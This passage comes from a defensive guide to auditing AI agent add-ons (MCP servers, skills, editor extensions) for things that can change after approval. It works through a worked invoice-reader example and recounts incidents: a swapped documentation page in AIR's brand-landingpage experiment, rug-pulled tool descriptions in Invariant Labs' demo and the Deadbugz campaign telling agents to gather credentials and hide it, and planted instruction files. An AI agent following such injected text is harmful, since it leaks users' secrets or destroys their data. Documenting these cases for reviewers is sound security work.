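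According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code collected the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names of environment variables. It then tried to gain lasting access by adding the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in remotely and opening a connection to the attacker's server. The remote login needed administrator rights, so it failed on most machines, but uninstalling the extension did not remove the key or the background scripts.

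Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, reports that at most 5,000 users may have received a tampered copy. It also corrects some early reports that the copy had come from Anthropic's own publishing account. The attack began with a storage key that Cursor had issued to its supplier Fireworks, which exposed it. The key opened a store of recorded agent sessions, some of which still contained passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal tools, found another credential there, and used it to place the tampered copies directly on the cache that served the marketplace.

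Anthropic never published the malicious code, and neither did Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace took its extensions. Heaton notes that Microsoft's marketplace and npm did not carry it either. A reviewer who examined the extension in any of those places would have found nothing wrong. The line for an automatic update should therefore name the publisher, the server that delivers the file to the user, and anyone who can write to that server.

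In the Amazon Q case, an official update added malicious code to an approved extension. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant with an extension for the editor VS Code. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to get a change into the extension's public source code, and Amazon included it in version 1.84.0. The added code was meant to start the assistant with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. Amazon learned of the problem from outside security researchers, withdrew the version and issued 1.85.0. The extension had been installed more than 900,000 times in total, but this figure does not measure how many people received version 1.84.0.

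### Skills that change at the source

Skills often have no package registry or version number. A listing points to a folder in a GitHub repository, and the installer copies whatever is in the folder at that moment. The copied files stay the same until somebody updates or reinstalls the skill. Copying can also lose the record of where the files came from. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that submitted skills no longer carried their original repository, path or version, which makes it hard to tell whether the source has changed since. Names don't reliably identify a skill either, since 58.73% of the skills Jia and colleagues studied shared a name with at least one other.

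Attackers used this in the campaign that the security company Zenity uncovered on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that they cloned existing skills under names close to the originals'. The clones did nothing malicious at first. Once they had a good number of installs, the attackers added instructions that told the agent to collect remote-login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and send them out. A reviewer who compared an early clone with the original would have found an unfamiliar owner and a slightly different name, but no harmful code.

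One family of these skills accounted for the 1.7 million installs mentioned earlier. Automated systems can install the same skill many times, so this figure does not measure how many people installed them, and Zenity could not say how many users lost data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the campaign took credentials from build machines as well as developers' own computers. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone appeared to be holding for later attacks. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills Zenity reported.

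An attacker can also take over a repository that a skill already uses. If the owner deletes or renames an account, for instance, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new files at the old address. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) summarises the company's earlier research on this method. It reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Users had approved a skill from its real maintainer before control of the address changed. The figures are AIR's own, and the company sells a vetted marketplace for such add-ons. Its summary mentions no stolen data or other damage, so the agent figure is better read as the number that could have received malicious files than as a count of victims.

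Some independent evidence suggests that abandoned addresses are common. Liu and colleagues had to drop 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, because the marketplace listing led to a repository that no longer existed. Many of those addresses are probably safe from takeover, since the original owner may have deleted only the repository and kept the account. The reviewer can check this by comparing the account's owner and history with the listing. The inventory should also record whether the listing names a commit, which is a fixed state of the repository, or a branch, which can change. However, AIR found a way around commit pins in four major coding agents.

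### How common the routes are

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates, dead links and very short files. They looked for 14 patterns, three of which concern the supply chain: unpinned dependencies, scripts fetched from outside, and deliberately unreadable code. An automated scanner and a language model together flagged 2,296 skills, or 7.4%, for at least one of the three.

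In a smaller sample of 1,218 skills, 156 (12.8%) had unpinned dependencies and 67 (5.5%) fetched outside scripts. These percentages don't represent skills in general, because the researchers deliberately included more of the rare and risky kinds. In the full set, the detector flagged 7.4% of skills for at least one of the three patterns, so the rate for either of these two can't be higher than that. On the hand-labelled test set, 84% of the detector's supply-chain findings were right and it found 82% of the real cases, but there were only 28 real cases.

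The ClawHub estimate of 910 skills is 1.9% of that registry, which is lower than 7.4% partly because it covers a narrower problem. A skill that lists a package without a version has an unpinned dependency, but it matches a ClawHub install pattern only if its text also contains a risky command. The hand-checking described above also lowered the estimate by removing many false matches. If we count missing lock files instead, the 2,966 npm skills without one make up 6.1% of ClawHub, not counting any Python skills with the same problem.

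These shares look small mainly because most skills contain no code. Liu and colleagues found that 88.5% of the skills they analysed consisted only of instructions. Later loading is bound to be more common among components that do run code, so a rate below 10% should give little reassurance to a reviewer whose component contains scripts or packages. All three studies counted skills, so they do not show how many MCP servers start with an unversioned `npx` or `uvx` command, which is the first thing to check in the invoice reader.

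### The invoice reader's inventory

The reviewer starts with the launch command shown earlier. It contains `npx`, `-y` and a package name without a version, so the first line of the inventory is the server itself. The reviewer then downloads the current release without running it and opens its `package.json`:

```json
{
  "name": "@example/invoice-reader",
  "version": "1.4.2",
  "dependencies": {
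    "@example/pdf-text": "^3.2.0",
    "@example/ocr": "*"
  }
}
```

The first dependency extracts text from ordinary PDFs, and the second recognises text in scanned ones. The range for the first allows any later 3.x release, and the asterisk for the second allows any version. The package contains no `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, so npm will choose versions for these two and everything they depend on each time it installs the server. Together the packages have the 80 maintainers counted earlier.

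This file has no install hook, but the reviewer finds one two levels down in the dependencies, in an image library that downloads a compiled program from its developer's website after installation. The source of the text-recognition package contains another web address. When a page has no readable text, the package downloads a language model, saves it in the user's cache folder and loads it. The reviewer finds no updater in the server's own code.

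| What can arrive later | Where the reviewer found it | Who can change it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new release of the server | The launch command, which has no version | The publisher and the npm registry | At the next start, or when npm's saved copy is gone |
| New releases of its dependencies | Version ranges in `package.json` files | 80 maintainers and the registry | When npm next installs the server |
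| A compiled image program | A `postinstall` entry in an indirect dependency | Whoever controls the developer's website | When npm next installs that library |
| A text-recognition model | A web address in the source of `@example/ocr` | Whoever controls that address | When the first scanned invoice arrives |

Most of this comes from one short launch command, and none of it appeared in the publisher's description of a tool that reads PDFs in one folder. Pinning the server to version 1.4.2 would change only the first line. The last two lines also add parties that a list of package maintainers would omit, because a website or storage address can change hands without a new npm release. An office that tested the invoice reader only on ordinary PDFs would not trigger the model download until a supplier sent a scan, so that download would be the easiest to miss in a trial.

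## Finding the instructions and settings a component can load later

The invoice reader's inventory so far lists only code. A component can also load text after approval, and a model that follows that text can take the same actions as code. If a skill tells an agent that can run commands to install a program by following a web page, the page's owner chooses what the agent installs. According to The Hacker News, an agent follows a skill's text with roughly the authority of a user's own prompt, so the page's owner gains much of that authority too.

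Each piece of text therefore needs the same entry as a piece of code. The entry should also record any instructions in the approved files for using the text. One skill may list a page as further reading, while another may include an instruction to carry out the steps on it. An attacker could put a prompt injection on either page, but in the second case the model already has an instruction to follow it.

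Instructions are harder to find than code because they have no fixed form. A launch command without a version looks much the same in every component, whereas an order to trust a web page can use any words and can sit far from the address it concerns. A text search still gives a starting list:

```sh
grep -rniE 'https?://|documentation|list_?changed|feature_?flag|remote_?config|policy' .
```

This can return hundreds of lines. The reviewer can set aside addresses that neither the program nor the model will open, then trace the rest.

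| Route | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Web page the agent should follow | SKILL.md and reference documents | Links, and any sentence that tells the model to act on them |
| Instruction file in a working folder | Folders where the user opens the agent | Files that other people or websites can place there |
| Tool definitions | The server's source and its reply to `tools/list` | Descriptions that depend on a download, a date or a counter |
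| Tools added after approval | The server's source and the application's settings | `listChanged`, and whether new tools wait for the user |
| Shared launch configuration | The project folder | MCP entries that other people can edit |
| Feature flags and policies | The component's source and the agent's settings | Addresses that supply settings |
| Remote address | MCP configuration and registry entry | The host name and its owner |

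Firmis Labs, a security vendor, scanned 40,059 skills from ClawHub and reported that 2,104 of them, about 5%, bring untrusted outside content into the agent's context. The 5% is only a rough estimate, because the scan's rules disproportionately flagged security tools, which may have legitimate reasons to read keys or scan ports.

### The brand-landingpage experiment

In June 2026 AIR published an experiment with a skill whose approved files contained no malicious code. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo wrote brand-landingpage, which has an agent interview the user about a brand and then generate a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. They say the preparation took less than an hour. They submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople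 and designers.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) quotes the steps in the skill that made the attack possible. Before starting the interview, the agent has to check that the Stitch SDK, the library programs use to access Stitch, is installed and up to date. It has to treat the SDK's documentation as "the ground truth". If the SDK is missing, the agent should install it, normally for the whole machine. It should handle the setup itself so that the user reaches the interview without "installation technicalities".

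Hoppe points out that all of this would be sensible advice in a legitimate skill for a new product. The attack depended on the addresses at the end of the file, which pointed to documentation at stitch-design.ai, a domain AIR controlled. Google's tool is at stitch.withgoogle.com.

At first AIR's address led to the setup page in the genuine Stitch documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced that page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these messages to count the agents it had reached. A real attacker could have used the script to read files or move data, within the limits of each agent's access.

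AIR reported that every scanner it tried had passed the skill, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. One of these verdicts is public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit of 23 April, *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated the skill safe. The audit recorded that the skill sent the agent to an outside page for installation, but it described stitch-design.ai as "the vendor's domain" and called the step standard setup.

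AIR changed the page after the scanners had checked a clean package, which is the usual explanation. But AIR already owned the domain when the scanner attributed it to the vendor. Hoppe thinks anyone who does not know Google's address by heart has no chance of noticing. This seems too pessimistic for a reviewer who has to write down who controls each address, because looking up Stitch on Google's own site would have led to a different domain. The same lookup would not help if an attacker later broke into Google's real documentation.

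The evidence for the experiment varies from one part to another:

| Part of the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The skill's steps and its links to stitch-design.ai | Hoppe quotes them from the file, still on GitHub in September 2026 |
| Acceptance into a popular repository | Hoppe followed the pull request and its review on GitHub |
| A clean result from one scanner | Gen Agent Trust Hub published it |
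| Clean results from all the scanners AIR tried | AIR's own report |
| The page swap and the script | AIR's own report |
| About 26,000 agents reached, some on corporate accounts | AIR's own report |
| The ability to take full control of every agent | AIR's own report |

AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace when it published these figures. Both The Hacker News and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* warn that nobody has independently confirmed them. The registry's listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), shows 27,500 installs. That is close to AIR's number but measures something else, because some users may have installed the skill without running it or run it only before the swap. Install counts can also be false. The company Orca Security found that anyone could inflate them on one skills marketplace without logging in, according to FAUN.dev's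 *Skill Issues*.

The method would work the same way with far fewer victims. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a payload until a fixed check accepts it. Scanners also disagree widely about ordinary skills. CraftedSignal (2026) reports that in research covering 238,180 skills, the share that failed a scan ranged from 3.79% to 41.93% depending on the scanner, so one clean result may depend as much on the choice of scanner as on the skill.

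### Honest documentation and files in the working folder

Even a page with an honest owner can send an agent to the wrong place. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that documentation on more than 100 websites referred to executable content that many AI agents install automatically. If nobody owns a name or address mentioned in the documentation, whoever registers it can decide what agents receive. A reviewer should therefore also list the packages and addresses that a linked page tells the agent to use.

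When a user opens a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex in a folder, the agent automatically reads the instruction files there, so instructions can reach the model without any link. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, reports that a website can place such a file in a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. The company showed that the method works on both agents and says it caught a live attempt on a customer's machine. One case from a vendor's own monitoring does not show how common the attack is, but it is a reason to inventory folders as well as links.

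For the invoice reader, this means finding out who can add files to the invoice folder. The tool opens only PDFs, but if the user starts the agent in that folder, the agent may read an instruction file that arrived with a supplier's attachments. Such files can also change the agent's settings. Mitiga found some that sent a model's traffic through an attacker's server.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

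An agent has to open a web page before the page can affect the model, but tool definitions reach the model without that step. The server can also return different text each time the client requests them.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) summarises a rug pull of this kind that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. A server first offered a harmless tool and later changed the tool's description. The new description manipulated the agent into using a separate, trusted WhatsApp server to send the user's chat history to an attacker.

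The malicious server did not need access to WhatsApp, because the model reads the definitions from all connected servers together, and text from one server can influence how the model uses another. The WhatsApp server did what the agent asked, using authority that the user had given it for other purposes. Someone reviewing only that server would have found no fault in it. An inventory entry for a tool definition should therefore list the agent's other tools, since they determine how much harm a changed description can do.

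A server can also add tools after it has been approved. If it advertises the `tools.listChanged` capability, a compatible client can refresh its tool list during a session. This is useful when, for example, a server can offer more tools after the user logs in. But if the application approves whole servers instead of individual tools, the model receives new, unreviewed tools on the same terms as reviewed ones.

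The reviewer should look for this capability in the server's source and check how the application responds to it. If the application adds new tools without asking, the inventory needs an entry for tools that may be added later. Even a server without the capability can return a different list of tools when the client next connects.

### Deadbugz

In August 2026, Pillar Security discovered a campaign, which it named Deadbugz, to spread a malicious MCP server called productivity-suite. The server's two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it, worked normally at first. After a client's third tool call, the server changed its replies to `tools/list` and to `prompts/get`, which requests a prompt template from the server. The new replies contained instructions for the agent to look for remote-login keys, cloud credentials, command history and other sensitive files, and to hide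 this from the user.

Pillar's researchers triggered the change with three harmless text requests and confirmed that the result matched the server's public source code. The malicious text was in the program from the start, so the change required no new release. The server sent the text only after a short test would probably have ended. A digest of the tool definitions would have changed after the third call, but a digest of the program's files would have stayed the same.

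The GitHub account zellkernel tried to spread the server through 23 pull requests to unrelated projects, all sent within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen of them added the server's remote address to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden Python file on the user's machine, and two proposed directory or other listings. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed and four were open, and no maintainer had merged any through GitHub's normal process. Fogel does not say how many users connected to the server and describes no stolen credentials.

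A careful reader of the source code could have found the counter and the hidden text. Reading the source would be less reliable for the 17 projects that offered a remote address, because the operator may run different code from what it publishes. A reviewer should search available source for descriptions that vary with a counter, a date or the user's identity. For any server, the reviewer should also save the definitions it returns at approval. The application or a person can then compare later definitions with the saved ones and ask for approval again if they differ.

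### Approved configuration that changes

A rug pull can also happen in the configuration that starts a server. CVE-2025-54136, a flaw in the code editor Cursor, involved the file that lists a project's MCP servers. Developers often share this file through the project's repository. When somebody added a server to it, Cursor asked each developer to approve the entry. It then linked the approval to the entry's name and did not check whether the command had changed.

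The security company Check Point found the flaw and called it MCPoison. An attacker who could write to the repository could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the entry's name. The next time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command under their account without requiring new approval. The flaw affected version 1.2.4 and earlier. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, in July 2025, by requiring approval again after any change to the entry.

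ETDI's wallpaper example showed the same weakness for tools, where the client recorded approval under the tool's name. When a configuration file is shared, anyone who can edit it is a possible attacker, and a colleague's stolen account may be enough for an attack. A reviewer should list every place the application reads MCP entries from, note who can write there and check whether the application compares the whole entry or only its name. If the invoice reader's entry is in a shared project file instead of the user's private settings, everyone with write access to the project can change it.

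### Feature flags and policies

A feature flag is a named setting that a publisher can change on its own server to turn part of a program on or off. A remote policy is similar but contains rules, such as which tools may run without asking the user. An employer or vendor may distribute one policy to thousands of installations. These mechanisms can improve security, since a publisher can use a flag to disable a faulty feature within minutes, much sooner than most users would install an update.

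A flag can also activate code that was present but unused during the review. The approved package then contains every instruction the program will run, but the reviewer may have skipped some as inactive, so code behind a flag needs the same review as the rest. The publisher may also send different flag values to different users, so a feature that is off in one installation may be on in another.

For each setting, the inventory should list the address that supplies it, the values the program accepts and the value it uses if the server does not respond. Without a response, some programs keep their last settings, while others return to defaults that may be less strict. The reviewer should also check whether each policy can loosen rules the user has set locally. A policy that can only add restrictions is much less risky than one that can approve tools on the user's behalf.

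### Addresses that change hands

Someone else can take control of an address without any change to the text that refers to it. According to CraftedSignal, researchers found 121 skills that depended on seven GitHub repositories open to takeover because their owners had renamed their accounts. The most popular skill had more than 2,000 downloads. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, writes in *Partnering with Air* that the 925 hijacked skills in AIR's research loaded prompts as well as dependencies from dead links. Whoever took over those links could have supplied instructions without sending any new code.

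Remote MCP servers can also move to a different host under the same registry name. A client that saved the old address will keep using it until somebody changes the configuration, while one that looks up the registry name again may connect to the new host. The old host can also forward requests elsewhere. If the publisher abandons the old domain after a move, clients that still use it may connect to a server run by the domain's next owner. The reviewer should record the host name, the owner of the domain and whether the client looks up the registry entry again.

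### How often MCP listings change

Kraishan's census of the public MCP registry measured changes in these listings. It covered all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, the earliest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, for a total of 37,160 comparisons.

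| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description changed | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

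Most servers with silent changes had changed their registry descriptions, which people use to choose a server and which can differ from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The 4.2% is closer to the risk of a rug pull. Most of those moves are probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A few servers, including one with 1,159 versions, might have distorted the result because they publish so often, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons changed the 4.2% by less than 0.05 percentage points.

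Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was 0 days, and three quarters had changed within 6.5 days. Kraishan infers that a server reviewed at installation typically changes the same day, but the median does not fully support this. The registry does not record when users install a server, so the time is measured from publication, and developers often correct a new listing within hours. A server installed three months later may be much more stable. The median also excludes almost half of the servers with several versions, which never changed in any of the three fields.

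Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding in the scan of their source code. Kraishan suggests that the changes and the findings both reflect a less mature development process, but does not claim that one causes the other. The comparison does not adjust for code size, which strongly predicted high-severity findings elsewhere in the study. A changing listing is a reason to inspect a server more closely, but not proof that it is unsafe.

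### What the census scanner could detect

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight classes of patterns. One person checked 42 findings from each of seven classes to measure the scanner's precision, the share of its findings that were real. The eighth class, hidden instructions in tool definitions, had no findings.

| What the scanner looked for | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share of servers |
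|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned or unverified dependencies | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| User's credential passed to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Requests to unchecked addresses | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Input that could run as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
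| Hidden instructions in tool definitions | 0% | No findings to check | Not calculated |

The scanner did well when the problem was visible in one line, such as a dependency without a version, but badly when it had to work out what the program later did with a value. A reviewer can therefore act on most warnings about unpinned dependencies, but should expect about five in six command-injection warnings to be false. The person checking the results also examined 120 files the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two, both involving credentials passed to another service.

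Kraishan found no hidden instructions in 14,353 servers, which is encouraging because demonstrations of that attack had received much attention. Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% for cases the scanner could detect. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, so overt attacks of this kind would still be rare.

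The scanner's patterns could have missed disguised wording, and the check of 120 unflagged files is too small to rule out a rare attack. The scan also read published source code and did not contact any running server, so it could not detect instructions that an operator added only to its own copy, or text that a server downloaded at start-up. The result is good evidence that crude hidden instructions were uncommon in the source code available in August 2026, but a reviewer cannot use it to predict what a particular remote server will return next month.

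### The invoice reader's instructions and settings

The reviewer now searches the invoice reader's source for text that can arrive later. One address did not belong in the code inventory because it returns no program. Each time the server starts, it downloads a settings file from the publisher's website:

```json
{
  "dateOrder": "day-first",
  "readScans": true,
  "toolNote": "Amounts include tax.",
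  "errorReportUrl": "https://errors.example.com/invoice-reader"
}
```

The program accepts only two values for `dateOrder`. The wrong one could turn 4 March into 3 April, which might make a payment late, but it cannot change anything else the program does. The `readScans` setting is also a simple switch, but it controls the text-recognition package, so turning it on can start the model download already listed in the code inventory. An office that received the program with this setting off would have no reason to expect that download.

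The other two settings accept free text. The server adds `toolNote` to the end of the `read_invoice` description, which the model reads before deciding whether to call the tool. Somebody who controls the publisher's website could replace the remark about tax with an instruction to open other files first. The server sends a report to `errorReportUrl` whenever it cannot read an invoice, and the source shows that the report includes any text it extracted. Changing this address would send parts of those invoices to a different recipient without involving the model.

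The reviewer finds no `listChanged` capability and only one tool in the source. The launch entry is in the user's private settings, so colleagues cannot change it through a shared project. The remaining lines of the inventory are these:

| What can arrive later | Who can change it | When a change takes effect | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date order | Whoever controls the publisher's website | At the next start | Dates in the results |
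| Scan setting | Whoever controls the publisher's website | At the next start | Whether the text-recognition package runs and downloads its model |
| Note in the tool definition | Whoever controls the publisher's website | At the next start, when the client requests the tool list | What the model does with any of its tools |
| Error-report address | Whoever controls the publisher's website | At the next failed invoice after a restart | Who receives text from invoices |
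| Instruction file in the invoice folder | Anyone who can place files there | When the user opens the agent in that folder | What the agent does with any of its tools |

The reviewer saves the current settings file and the server's full reply to `tools/list` with the inventory. Pinning the package and all its dependencies would not control the items in the first four lines, because the program would still request its settings from the website at every start.

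## Packaging a component so that it needs no downloads

The two inventories list nine things that can change the invoice reader's behaviour after approval. Packaging can remove eight of them. It can't remove the ninth, an instruction file that somebody places in the invoice folder, because that file doesn't come from the component.

The aim is a self-contained component, one whose approved files include everything it executes or obeys. The publisher is in the best position to make one, but an office can also repackage an open-source component for its own use if the licence allows. The steps go in this order:

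1. Remove the features and dependencies the component can do without.
2. Fix the whole dependency tree in a lock file that has a digest for every package.
3. Copy the necessary code, data files and documentation into the package.
4. Turn off install scripts and do their useful work once, during the build.
5. Build the package once, in a controlled environment.
6. Record the digest of the finished package.
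7. Start it with the network disconnected.

### Removing what the component does not need

Features are a sensible place to start, because dropping one can remove a whole branch of the dependency tree. The invoice reader downloads four settings at every start. The publisher can move the date order and the scan switch into a local settings file and write the note about tax into the tool description. The publisher can also drop the error report, because the server can return an error message to the agent instead. These changes remove four of the eight items without changing any dependencies.

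The publisher keeps text recognition because some suppliers send scans, even though it needs the downloaded model and, here, the image library with its compiled program. An office that receives only ordinary PDFs could ask for a build without it. That build would be smaller and would expose less code to malicious files.

If a remaining dependency does very little, such as padding numbers or formatting dates, the publisher can replace it with a few lines of its own code, much as Ding and Stevens did for popular Python libraries. A PDF parser is a poor candidate for replacement because a new one would lack years of fixes for malformed files.

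### Locking the whole tree

npm's lock file, `package-lock.json`, has an entry for every direct and indirect dependency. A shortened one looks like this:

```json
"node_modules/@example/pdf-text": {
  "version": "3.6.0",
  "integrity": "sha512-Vt9k...",
  "dependencies": { "@example/pdf-fonts": "^2.1.0" }
}
```

The last line still contains a version range, but the font library has its own entry elsewhere in the file, with one version and one digest. During installation, npm checks each download against its digest and stops if one doesn't match.

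The build should use `npm ci`, which installs the versions in the lock file and fails if that file disagrees with `package.json`. `npm install` can rewrite the lock file instead. Python's pip has a similar check, `--require-hashes`, which requires a hash for every package in the requirements file.

A lock file cannot show whether a version is safe. If the publisher creates the lock file during the few hours when a malicious release is online, every later build will install that release.

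### Why pinning only direct dependencies does little

The publisher could skip the lock file and replace the two ranges in `package.json` with exact versions. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured the effect of doing this in npm. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm, all active and fairly popular. For each project, they made a second copy of `package.json` that pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range allowed. npm then resolved both dependency trees as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. Nobody updated either copy by hand during the simulated year.

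| Average per project | Original version ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the tree that accept new versions | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

On average, pinning blocked about 1% of the links through which a malicious update could arrive, while the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose by 27%. A typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, so its developers controlled only a small part of the dependency tree.

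The effect also depended on the size of the tree. Let *n* be the number of links that accept new versions and *s* the number of packages in the tree. In a regression that compared each project with itself, He and colleagues estimated the effect of pinning as

change in ln(*n* + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 ln *s*

With these coefficients, pinning leaves roughly 28% fewer such links in a tree of 10 packages and 12% fewer in a tree of 100, but 6% more in a tree of 1,000. In the study, the crossover was at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

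The increase comes from the way npm resolves version conflicts. When several packages need the same library, npm looks for one version that suits them all. If there isn't one, it installs two or more copies. Suppose the invoice reader accepts `pdf-text` 3.2.0 or later, `ocr` needs 3.4.0 or later, and npm installs 3.6.0 for both. If the publisher then pins the invoice reader's `pdf-text` to 3.2.0, which is too old for `ocr`, npm installs 3.2.0 for the invoice reader and 3.6.0 for `ocr`.

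Each copy of `pdf-text` brings its own dependencies. If every release has four, all with version ranges, the original tree has seven links that accept new versions: two from the server, one from `ocr` and four from `pdf-text`. Pinning both direct dependencies stops the server's two links from accepting new versions, but the extra copy of `pdf-text` adds four links that do, bringing the total to nine.

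More links increase the exposure only when the older copy of `pdf-text` needs a package, or an old version range, that the newer one doesn't. If both copies use the same four libraries, the number of packages whose next release could get in falls from six to five, because `ocr` can no longer change. The simulation probably overstates the number of conflicts, since a developer would normally pin the version in use today rather than the oldest one allowed. Most other package managers allow only one version of each library, so He and colleagues expect direct pinning to have little benefit there but not to make things worse.

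These problems are not a reason to avoid a lock file for the full dependency tree. A lock file may contain two copies of a library, but neither changes until somebody regenerates the file. He et al. recommend that application developers freeze the entire tree, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. Freezing can still leave old vulnerabilities in place, in indirect dependencies as well as direct ones.

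They also simulated what would happen if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages reviewed every update and pinned their dependencies. The average reach of an attack on one of npm's 1,000 most influential packages fell by 30% when those maintainers pinned only direct dependencies, and by 76% when they could pass their whole pinned tree on to users. Both figures assume that the maintainers catch every malicious update immediately, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

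The publisher of the invoice reader could include its pinned dependency tree in an `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, but users would still have to download all the packages. Shipping the packages inside the component avoids these downloads.

### Copying in code, models and documentation

In the build environment, `npm ci --ignore-scripts` downloads the locked packages into the `node_modules` folder without running their install scripts. The publisher then includes that folder in the component's package. Some build tools merge and compress all the code into one file that a reviewer can barely follow, so the publisher should leave the code readable.

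npm doesn't manage the text-recognition model, so the publisher has to package it separately. The publisher downloads the file once, checks its digest against one from the model's developer if there is one, and places the file in the package. The library then has to load that copy. If the library has no option for a local path, the publisher must change its source code. Version 12 of npm added commands for keeping such patches, which makes the change easier to find and review later.

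A skill's text also needs to be self-contained. If SKILL.md sends the agent to a web page for setup instructions, the author can save the relevant part in the skill's folder, note its source and date, and direct the agent to that file. The old link can stay as a reference for people, but the author has to remove any sentence that gives the online version precedence. In AIR's brand-landingpage experiment, reviewers with a local copy would have seen the same text that agents later followed. A local copy goes out of date, and an agent may then try a command that no longer works, but the user can at least see that failure.

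A skill that reuses other skills also needs copies of them and of everything they depend on. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers in one installable plugin. GitHub published the standard in August 2026 with AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. A reviewer still has to open the plugin. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) points out that a plugin's MCP entry may be just the address of a remote server, whose operator can change what it returns without a commit or a review.

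### Install scripts

For most of npm's history, installing a package also ran any install scripts in its dependencies by default. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs a dependency's `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts only if the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses without explicit permission.

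The change also covers packages that contain a file called `binding.gyp`. Older versions of npm automatically compile native code from this file, even when `package.json` lists no script. The security company Socket reports that attackers had already used such files to run code during installation, which let them avoid scanners that look only for script entries. A reviewer should therefore also look for `binding.gyp` when searching for install hooks.

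GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that in older versions of npm, a Git dependency could run code through its own settings file even with `--ignore-scripts` set. From version 11.10.0, adding `--allow-git=none` prevents this. Other package managers restricted dependency scripts before npm did. Robert, who checked the release dates in the npm registry, found that pnpm turned them off by default in January 2025, eighteen months before npm. Bun runs them only for packages that the project lists as trusted.

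When npm 12 blocks a script, it prints a warning and finishes the installation anyway, which can leave a component incomplete. The invoice reader would install without the image library's compiled program and then fail on the first scan. The setting `strict-allow-scripts` turns the warning into an error, which suits a build because the publisher finds out straight away. npm saves script approvals in a project's `package.json`, but `npx` has no project, so its users must allow scripts with a command-line option. Some will probably allow more than the component needs just to get it working.

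The publisher can spare users that decision by compiling the image program from source during the build and shipping the result. If no source is available, the publisher has to download the program once, record its digest and treat it as code that nobody has reviewed. Even if install scripts are blocked, malicious code in the library itself still runs when the server loads the library.

### Building once and recording the digest

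The publisher should build the component once for each operating system and processor type, and give all users on the same platform the same file. If each user's machine assembles the component separately, the results can differ.

A suitable build environment starts clean each time, uses fixed versions of Node.js and the compiler, and contains no publishing or cloud credentials for a malicious dependency to steal. It needs network access only to download the locked packages and the model. The publisher then disconnects it and builds the component, so anything that still tries to download fails during the build, where the publisher can see it.

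The build instructions also need to be pinned. Red Hat gives the example of GitHub Actions, which are reusable build steps. If a project refers to one as `@main`, each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time.

For the invoice reader, the main commands are these:

```sh
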